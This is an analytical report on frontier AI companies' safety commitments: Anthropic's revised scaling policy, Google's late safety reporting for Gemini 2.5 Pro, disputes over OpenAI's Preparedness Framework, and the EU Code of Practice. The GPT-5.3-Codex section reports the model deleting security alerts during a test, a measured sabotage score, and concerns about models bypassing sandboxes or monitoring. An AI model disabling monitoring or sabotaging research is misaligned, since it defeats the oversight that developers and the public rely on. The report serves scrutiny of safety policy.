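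Anthropic's argument shows why a unilateral pause might do little good, but the company knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it made the pledge anyway. It could have kept a narrower promise, such as a pause of fixed length while it asked governments and other companies to respond. GovAI is right that a promise nobody intends to keep is worse than none, since it misleads people about how safe they are. That is a reason to make the change early and openly, but the new promise is still weaker than the old one.

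### The threshold in November 2026

Under its revised policy, Anthropic considers the automated research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely. Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

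Anthropic has had trouble with this definition. In April 2026 it clarified that progress itself had to double, not just researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where AI was speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. The July change has a sensible rationale, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach.

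In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. After examining an unredacted copy, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

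Zinner reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had said in a system card that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet it. The two statements are compatible, because the threshold can depend on a company's rate of progress as well as on what one model can do. But the competitor appendix applies to a highly capable *model*, and if Anthropic meets the threshold because of its rate of progress, it is not obvious which model, if any, counts as highly capable.

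Outsiders cannot easily check the determination either. Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts from METR's public findings, saying they could help other developers move faster. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He promised a report on where the company stood in relation to its policy.

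On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* noted that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same essay. In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. The delay is evidence that a company can show restraint without an unconditional pledge. But Anthropic presented it as a voluntary step and chose its length, so outsiders who thought six weeks too short had no promise to cite.

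### Whether a public revision breaks a promise

Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in the changelog. It does not have to give the public advance notice, ask for comments or get approval from anyone outside the company.

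If the policy is only a promise to follow the current version and to publish changes, none of these revisions broke it. Anthropic has always described the policy as a living document, and some revisions have clearly improved it. After version 3.0, for example, readers pointed out unclear wording on automated research, and Anthropic corrected it within six weeks. A company that could never amend its policy would probably promise very little.

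The pledge to pause is harder to defend in this way. Its purpose was to restrain Anthropic when restraint became difficult, and a pledge that the company can withdraw because of that difficulty provides little restraint. The person who led the rewrite said the policy was never meant to bind Anthropic regardless of what other developers did, but acknowledged that it easily gave that impression and that Anthropic was responsible for this. People who chose to work for the company or support it partly because of the pledge therefore have a fair complaint, even though Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the text.

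Publishing a revision lets outsiders see that a promise has changed, but by then it may be too late to object. Anthropic could reduce this problem by announcing weaker standards several months in advance, or by applying them only to models whose training begins after the announcement. Under either rule, the May 2025 footnote would have come too late to change the security standard for Claude Opus 4.

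## The Seoul commitments and the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Anthropic published its framework before any company had promised a government that it would write one. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The best-documented dispute over the commitments came in 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report and argued that the release was only an experiment.

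### What the Seoul text covers

AGORA's copy of the commitments defines frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that can perform many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Every mention of a model in the commitments refers only to a frontier model. Narrow scientific tools, including the kind of drug-discovery system that worried Withers, are excluded because they are not general-purpose. The definition also covers products that combine a model with other tools, such as a research assistant that searches the web, because it includes "systems". The text names no models or benchmarks, and like the White House texts, it leaves each company to decide whether a model with mixed results qualifies.

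The eight numbered commitments leave many other decisions to the signatories.

| Paragraph | What the companies promised | What each company decides |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment | What counts as deployment, and when to use outside evaluations |
| II | To set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable | Where the thresholds lie |
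| III | To explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | To set out what happens if a model exceeds a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy it | Whether the safeguards are good enough |
| V | To keep investing in better assessments and safeguards | How much to invest |
| VI | To assign staff, resources and responsibility for all this | How much is sufficient |
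| VII | To be publicly transparent about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI | What is too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish |
| VIII | To explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders help to assess the risks | How much detail to give, and when |

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in these paragraphs. A separate passage, which closely resembles the White House list of 2023, lists "current best practices" that the companies also promised to follow. One is to "publicly report" a model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate uses. Much of the argument about Gemini concerned the words "publicly report".

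Companies may change their approach to the eight commitments if they publish the changes and their reasons, but it is unclear how much they may change. Paragraph IV has no exception for competition, yet since February 2026 Anthropic has promised to delay a dangerous model only in certain competitive situations. Anthropic published its reasons, so it could argue that its approach had merely evolved. But it is not obvious that a company allowed to change how it keeps a promise may also drop part of that promise.

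### Frameworks by the Paris deadline

The deadline for the companies to publish their frameworks was the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Three days before the deadline, the British government added Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies 01.AI and Minimax to its list of signatories, bringing the total to twenty.

A few weeks after the summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarized its existing practices without setting out a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. If neither document counts, at most eleven of the twenty signatories and at most ten of the original sixteen met the deadline.

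By December 2025 the total had risen to twelve. The only change in METR's list was the addition of Nvidia, so none of the original signatories that missed the deadline had published a framework in the following ten months.

Some of the companies without a framework may believe they have no frontier model for one to cover. The text partly supports this view, since it describes the framework as a way of showing how a company develops and deploys its *frontier* models responsibly. But the companies promised to publish a framework by a particular date, and the text has no exemption for those behind the frontier. A signatory in that position could have published a page explaining why none of its models were covered yet.

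The Midas Project (2025) judged that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. METR does not list Meta or xAI among the companies without a framework, so the Midas Project was presumably judging the frameworks' contents as well as their existence.

The comparison in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* supports this stricter view. Nine of the twelve published frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only six contain both kinds of condition as well as capability thresholds: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The other six companies have not necessarily broken their commitments, because the Seoul text allows thresholds based on measures other than capability, such as estimated risk. Still, paragraph IV covers both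 development and deployment, so a framework that deals with only one is incomplete.

### What companies had promised at Bletchley

The Seoul text is especially loose about letting outsiders test a model before release. Four major developers had already agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment at the first AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), was to do the testing. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four developers had not yet given the institute access.

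Whether those three had broken a promise depends on what they had agreed to hand over and which models they had released since November. Computer Weekly asked the British science department whether voluntary promises were enough given these problems, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

The Seoul text is weaker on this subject, though, than the Bletchley promise as Computer Weekly describes it. Under paragraph I, companies "should" consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and these may come from independent evaluators, a company's home government, or other bodies that its government chooses. The home government is that of the country where the company is headquartered. For Google that is the United States, although Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, is headquartered in London. The Seoul text therefore gave AISI no clear right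 to see a Google model before its public release.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro from March to August 2025

In *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), described Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental as Google's most advanced model and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Developers and paying users of the Gemini app could use it immediately. Four days later Google opened it to everyone. In an announcement reproduced by Android Authority (2025), the company said it wanted the model in more people's hands as soon as possible.

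| Date in 2025 | What happened | Days after first release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google released the experimental model to developers and paying users | 0 |
| 29 March | Google began offering it to all users of the Gemini app | 4 |
| 16 April | Google published a short model card for the "preview" version | 22 |
| 28 April | Google expanded the card to 17 pages, with results on dangerous capabilities | 34 |
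| 17 June | Google made the model generally available | 84 |
| Late June | Google published a longer technical report | About three months |
| 29 August | British parliamentarians published their letter | 157 |

Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after the model's release on 25 March.

The model clearly fell within the Seoul definition. The benchmark table in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) shows it ahead of its rivals in several fields, but not all. On one programming test, for example, it scored 63.8%, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3%. Google might have used such mixed results to argue that the model fell outside the White House wording of July 2023, but not the Seoul wording. Google did not claim that Gemini was out of scope.

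The first card contained little about severe risks. It reported that, in automated tests, the model broke Google's content rules slightly less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also stated that Google had run the tests in its Frontier Safety Framework, which cover dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, but left out the results. It did not mention any outside testers. TIME reports that the longer version of 28 April described "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and that it mentioned outside testers without naming them.

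### The parliamentarians' letter and Google's reply

Sixty British parliamentarians, later 63, signed the open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI UK. They included members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures as well as Westminster. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (PauseAI UK, 2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". The letter relied on three parts of the Seoul text: assessment before deployment, public transparency, and explanation of how outsiders are involved.

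The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and give the dates of their tests. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the campaign's supporting document, distinguishes between the violations more carefully than the letter does. It accuses Google of breaking the spirit of paragraph I, by reporting late and without mentioning outside tests, and of explicitly breaking paragraph VIII, by not revealing whether governments had taken part.

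Google denied breaking any promise. In April it told Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that suggestions it had done so were "inaccurate". In August a spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that AISI and others had rigorously checked Gemini 2.5, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google also named three outside testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

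Asked in July to assess Google's compliance, the British government's science department said that it expected signatories to stand by their agreements and that AISI was in discussion with all major developers. In its written answer, *Google* (Clark, 2025), the department also welcomed a new safety framework from the company, but gave no view on whether the release of Gemini had broken its earlier commitment.

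### Whether an experimental release is a deployment

The Seoul text does not define deployment. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, implied a definition on 3 April when she explained to TechCrunch why Gemini 2.5 Pro had no safety report. According to TIME, she said Google used experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. She said the company would publish a model card when the model was ready for its production launch.

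This is a reasonable way to treat a small trial, and it might have justified a short delay while only developers and subscribers had access. It became much harder to defend on 29 March, when Google began offering the model to hundreds of millions of people who used the app for free. Doshi gave her explanation several days after that. A model released that widely can still be unfinished, but people can misuse it whether or not Google regards their use as feedback.

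Google's labels also had little to do with changes in the model. The April card for the "preview" version took its benchmark scores from the experimental one, and PauseAI describes the two as essentially the same. Google announced general availability on 17 June in *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* (Doshi, 2025), but told developers in *Gemini 2.5* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025) that nothing had changed since the preview of 5 June. The substantial changes came during the preview period. 9to5Google mentions a big upgrade to the model's programming ability in May and a further update in early June. If a company's duties depend on how it labels a model, it can postpone those duties for as long as it likes by continuing to call the model a preview.

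The parliamentarians were therefore right that Google had deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro, in any ordinary sense of the word, by 29 March at the latest. But this supports their case less than the letter implies, because deployment in paragraph I determines when a company must *assess* a model, and Google said it had tested Gemini before release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, wrote on X that the thin model card suggested Google had not finished its safety testing, though he also considered that it might be withholding the results. The letter contains no evidence that the tests had not taken place.

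The promise to report publicly, however, does not mention deployment. It applies to any frontier model at any stage, so calling the release experimental could not exempt Google from it.

### Whether "publicly report" sets a time

Neither that promise nor paragraph VII contains a deadline. Read literally, they required Google only to report at some point, so the June report complied as fully as one published on the day of release would have. The drafters evidently could have set a deadline for reporting, since they set one for the frameworks.

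On the literal reading, however, a company may report whenever it likes, so nobody can accuse it of breaking the promise until it announces that it will never report. In late August 2025, xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July, and on this reading it too was in compliance. The reports are meant to help people outside the company judge a model's risks while they are deciding whether and how to use it. A report that arrives after months of public use is too late for people who used the model in those months, so a more sensible interpretation is that the company should report at release or very soon afterwards.

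Industry practice partly supports this interpretation, since GPT-5 and several other models came with reports on the day of release. But the practice was too inconsistent to set an unwritten deadline. OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research, an online research tool, 22 days after launch, as long as Google took to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1.

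Google had made similar promises before Seoul. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, point to the White House commitments and to a code of conduct the G7 adopted in October 2023. They think the White House commitments almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those commitments tie reports to significant public releases, so they fit the parliamentarians' complaint better than the Seoul text does, although neither sets a deadline.

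On timing, Google followed the wording of the Seoul commitments but not their purpose. The 22-day delay was less serious than it looks in isolation, since other companies had done the same. The lack of any published results on severe risks until the 34th day is harder to excuse. Google said it had finished its pre-release tests by 25 March, so it could at least have published a summary of the results.

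### What Google had to disclose about outside testers

Paragraph VIII is the better basis for the complaint. A company that promises to explain how governments are involved, "if at all", must at least say whether they are. When Nolan and Kahn asked in April whether the British or American institutes had evaluated the model, Google did not answer. The expanded model card mentioned only unnamed outsiders, and PauseAI found no names in later reports through June. Google answered TIME five months after the release.

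Google could reply that paragraph VIII calls for a general account of how the company works with outsiders, not one for each model. The wording allows this reading, because it refers to "their AI models and systems" collectively, and it sets no deadline. PauseAI's charge of an explicit breach is therefore a little too strong, but Google had no good reason to leave such a simple question unanswered. Paragraph VII allows companies to withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive information, and it is hard to see how the fact of a government test could be either.

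Google's eventual answer, that AISI's testing began after the model's release, raised a more serious problem than its silence had. Testing after release may lead a company to add safeguards or withdraw a model, but it cannot inform the decision to release it. Google had already given AISI earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate. The Seoul text permits what Google did because it lets companies judge when outside evaluations are appropriate. The spokesperson's statement in August that AISI's checks were part of the "development process" could easily have led readers to think the checks took place before the public had access.

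### What Google did with later versions

In its model card of 16 April, Google promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available. It published the report as promised, within two weeks of general availability on 17 June. The company told Kahn and Nolan that it would publish such a report "once per model family".

That policy creates a scope problem because Google's fuller reports cover model families, while the Seoul commitments apply to individual models. Bankston worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for purposes such as programming or cybersecurity, even though fine-tuning can markedly change a model's behaviour. A family can also change substantially before its report appears, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in May and June.

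By mid-2026 Google had moved on to Gemini 3.5. In Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026), Doshi said that evaluations had expanded beyond "traditional harms". Broader testing is welcome, but it does not meet the parliamentarians' request for a fixed date for each report and the names of the people who had tested the model.

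## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: three disputes over one company's wording

OpenAI has twice told critics that a safety requirement did not apply to the model in question, whereas Google never denied that the Seoul commitments covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI published the first version of its frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, it promised "clearer operational guidance" on how it evaluates models and discloses the results, but ten months later it described the wording of one requirement as "ambiguous".

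### What the April 2025 version covers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless OpenAI has already documented adequate safeguards for the risks involved. The thresholds, High and Critical, cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI set them to address only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

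The company gives four examples of what the framework covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally, such as its reasoning models o1 and o3
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks with little supervision) that substantially advances the frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use
- an existing model whose conditions of use change significantly, for instance because OpenAI releases the weights
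- an incremental update, or a smaller model derived from a larger one, whose abilities increase by an unexpectedly large amount

Like Anthropic's current policy, the framework can cover a model that does not outperform any other. But before running the full tests, OpenAI has to judge whether a model might reach a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides doubtful cases. OpenAI's fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no extra safeguards, unless the company has reason to think their abilities have grown significantly.

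The framework does not define "frontier model" or "major deployments". OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead "for major deployments". An agent that only employees use could fall within the framework without being a major deployment.

Even for models clearly in scope, it is debatable how much OpenAI has promised. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), Coggins, Daniell and colleagues analysed which actions the framework requires, encourages or merely allows, and reached the conclusion stated in the title. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The company also calls the safeguards for each threshold "guidelines", although most of the entries begin with "require".

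### Deep research: a launch 22 days before the system card

At the beginning of February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, which searches the web on its own and writes long reports. On 7 February, OpenAI (2025) published an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris summit, explaining that it could continue developing only models that scored "high" or below once safeguards were in place. People already using deep research could not yet look up its score, because OpenAI did not publish the system card until 22 days after the launch.

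Google faced the same objection two months later over Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI said in the system card that it had tested deep research before giving it to paying subscribers. If so, the company assessed the tool in time, but this does not explain why it needed another three weeks to publish the results.

The delay did not clearly break any promise, since neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for reports. OpenAI could also have argued that the White House text covers only models, and that deep research is a product built around one. The Seoul text, however, covers both models and products built around them.

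The April 2025 framework partly settles this question because it covers agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier. A successor to deep research could be in scope even if the underlying model were not new. But OpenAI again set no deadline for publication, so a system card published 22 days after launch would still comply with the text.

### GPT-4.1: a model that OpenAI placed outside the frontier

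OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, the day before it published Version 2 of the framework. In the system card for o3, released two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI called o3 its first launch under Version 2. The December 2023 version therefore still applied to GPT-4.1, though the dispute is also a good test of the new wording.

OpenAI's defence that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model is plausible as a claim about capability. The company already sold o1 and was about to release o3, the two models it later named as examples of the frontier. It also wrote in the new framework that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, with or without safeguards. If GPT-4.1 was weaker than those models, it was unlikely to reach a threshold.

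That would explain why GPT-4.1 needed no special safeguards, but not why it had no system card. Under the April 2025 text, the duty to publish depends on whether a deployment is "major", and a cheap model that thousands of businesses build into their products might qualify even if it is far from the frontier. CyberScoop's observation that OpenAI had published reports for earlier fine-tuned models also suggests that the company had not previously reserved such reports for its best systems.

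OpenAI could reply that a deployment outside the framework cannot be a major deployment under it. This is probably the better reading, because the company promises to publish *Preparedness Framework* results, and a model outside the framework might have none. But outsiders then have to take the company's word about the model's abilities, because the evidence would normally appear in a system card. With little effort, OpenAI could have made its answer checkable by publishing a single page of the test results that put GPT-4.1 below the frontier.

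### GPT-5.3-Codex: one condition or two

The third dispute concerned safeguards rather than publication. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, with a detailed system card. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but could not rule it out. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model's use at scale.

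The Midas Project, the watchdog that had found Anthropic's deleted promises, objected that OpenAI did not appear to have implemented the misalignment safeguards its framework required at this level. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

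The disputed requirement is in a table, whose row for High cyber capability has one column for risks and another for safeguards.

| Column | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| Risks | Automation could greatly increase the volume of cyberattacks |
| | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's control of all other risks |
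| Safeguards | High-standard security controls |
| | High-standard safeguards against misuse, for external deployment |
| | High-standard safeguards against misalignment, "for large-scale internal deployment" |
| | Contributions to better cyberdefence |

The framework uses the words "in conjunction with" only in its description of a risk. The safeguards column does not mention autonomy.

The table's layout gives some support to OpenAI's reading. The company describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", so each presumably addresses a risk in the neighbouring column. Safeguards against misuse address the first risk, and those against misalignment address the second, which arises only if the model is also autonomous.

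The case for the critics' reading is stronger. OpenAI made the misalignment safeguards conditional on large-scale internal deployment and could easily have added autonomy as a second condition. Another part of the framework lists a model's lack of autonomy among the arguments OpenAI may use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are adequate. This implies that the company should document the lack of autonomy to meet the requirement, not treat it as an exemption. When the framework came out in April 2025, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

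Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was unambiguous. That slightly overstates the case, because the two columns are linked, but a careful reader would not have guessed OpenAI's interpretation from the safeguards column alone.

The choice between the readings changes which models need safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses them internally on a large scale:

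| Cyber capability | Long-range autonomy | Critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Demonstrated | Required | Required |
| High | Ruled out | Required | Not required |
| High | Uncertain | Required | Depends on how OpenAI treats the uncertainty |
| Below High | Any level | Not required | Not required |

GPT-5.3-Codex belongs in the third row. OpenAI told Nolan that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because the tests had not demonstrated it, yet assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out.

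Autonomy is hard to measure partly because of an earlier change to the framework. Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked "model autonomy" as a separate risk category. The new version split it up and made long-range autonomy only a "research category", because OpenAI thought it did not yet understand the danger well enough. That was a defensible reason not to give autonomy a threshold, but it also makes autonomy a poor test of whether another safeguard applies.

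High cyber capability and long-range autonomy also overlap. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as carrying out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. A model that reaches High by automating complete cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets will usually be close to having that autonomy, although OpenAI's definition also includes deceiving people where an attack requires it. The autonomy condition matters more for a model that reaches High the other way, by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it could not rule out either ability for that model.

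### What the tests of GPT-5.3-Codex showed

OpenAI's own results were mixed. In its simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed eight. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise the model found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that recorded security alerts, and deleted the alerts. The model was playing an attacker, so this does not show that it would turn against OpenAI, but disabling monitoring is the ability that the disputed row describes.

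Other tests favour the company. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a set designed to measure how well a model plans multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes gave up or asked for hints, despite instructions not to. The Midas Project responded to the claim about autonomy by pointing out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. But those benchmarks don't measure whether a model can conduct a cyberattack unaided, so they cannot settle the matter either.

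Apollo Research, which also tested the model, recorded a score of 0.88 out of 1 for sabotaging AI research, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo found little covert deception, and its sabotage tasks were short, with explicit instructions to do harm. But it warned that the increase might reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI had made that kind of argument about autonomy.

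The cyber safeguards that OpenAI describes in the card, such as refusals, conversation monitoring and identity checks, are meant to stop malicious customers and would do little about a misaligned model inside the company. OpenAI may have had other protections for its internal systems, since it later wrote that it had long monitored its own coding agents. By arguing that the High standard did not apply, OpenAI avoided the question of whether these protections met it in February 2026.

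The Midas Project also accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The state attorney general's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action was public when her article appeared on 10 February.

OpenAI said it had tried to clarify the wording in the system card, but the card came out with the model, so nobody could object to the new interpretation before OpenAI relied on it. The Midas Project was right that an unclear rule was a reason to revise the framework before the release. If OpenAI had always meant to require both conditions, adding "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to the safeguards column would have made that clear.

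### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI can also lower its requirements openly because of what a competitor does. The framework's competitor clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must be able to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that field, but only under three conditions:

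1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model that can help novices make known biological weapons, and users can easily remove its safeguards. OpenAI could relax its biological safeguards, but not its cybersecurity safeguards. It might argue that anyone determined to misuse a model would download the rival's, so the change would add little danger. The third condition would then require very little, because almost any safeguard is better than one that users can remove.

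The clause is stricter than Anthropic's later appendix when the evidence about rivals is poor, because OpenAI's safeguards still apply in that case and Anthropic's promise to delay does not.

The first condition is still weak because OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. Several companies could each decide that relaxing their safeguards would add little to an existing risk, yet together add a great deal. OpenAI says it included the third condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but a company can satisfy it by keeping slightly stronger safeguards than the worst developer. The clause also does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves its own.

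A rival's behaviour can also influence OpenAI when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, because the group routinely considers the existing risk from other companies' models. The framework does not repeat the three conditions for this decision. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards partly because of a competitor without calling the decision an adjustment or announcing it.

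### Changes since February 2026

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI now designates the new document as its framework under California's law. The new framework covers externally deployed models that meet the legal definitions, as well as some internal uses where a model might evade oversight. It repeats the definition of High cyber capability almost word for word, as "Tier 2", but its table of tiers does not list the safeguards each tier requires. A complaint like the Midas Project's would probably be harder to bring under California law today, because the disputed row is in the Preparedness Framework.

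The same row came into dispute again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company told Fortune (2026) that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

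OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the revised framework would bring together safeguards for training and deployment, but gave no date. Some new rules took effect before the revision. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools, whether or not the model has long-range autonomy.

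Astra exposed a different gap in the April 2025 text. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of any model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached it. By 18 August many Astra workloads were on hold, but OpenAI allowed training and evaluations that met its new security requirements.

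On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical and described the safeguards such models needed, but still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI had not first published the expected update to the framework. It can argue that *Path to Astra* was enough, because it had promised to specify safeguards, not to publish them in a new version of the framework.

OpenAI kept using the existing categories in the autumn. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which had a Critical rating, to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards separately for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI presented this as an account of how it manages risk, not as the revised framework it had announced in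 August.

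## The EU Code of Practice: a compute threshold and a choice of chapters

OpenAI could answer its critics by interpreting a framework it had written itself. A company's own interpretation counts for less in the European Union, where a law, the AI Act, determines which models need safety testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary, ready-made way for companies to meet the Act's compulsory requirements.

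### How a voluntary code sits on top of a law

The AI Act places two sets of duties on providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and offer them in the EU. Article 53 generally requires providers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

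The Code's chapters follow this division. The Transparency and Copyright chapters help companies comply with Article 53, and the Safety and Security chapter with Article 55. The European Commission confirms on its page about *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance, and it offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign has to show compliance in some other way.

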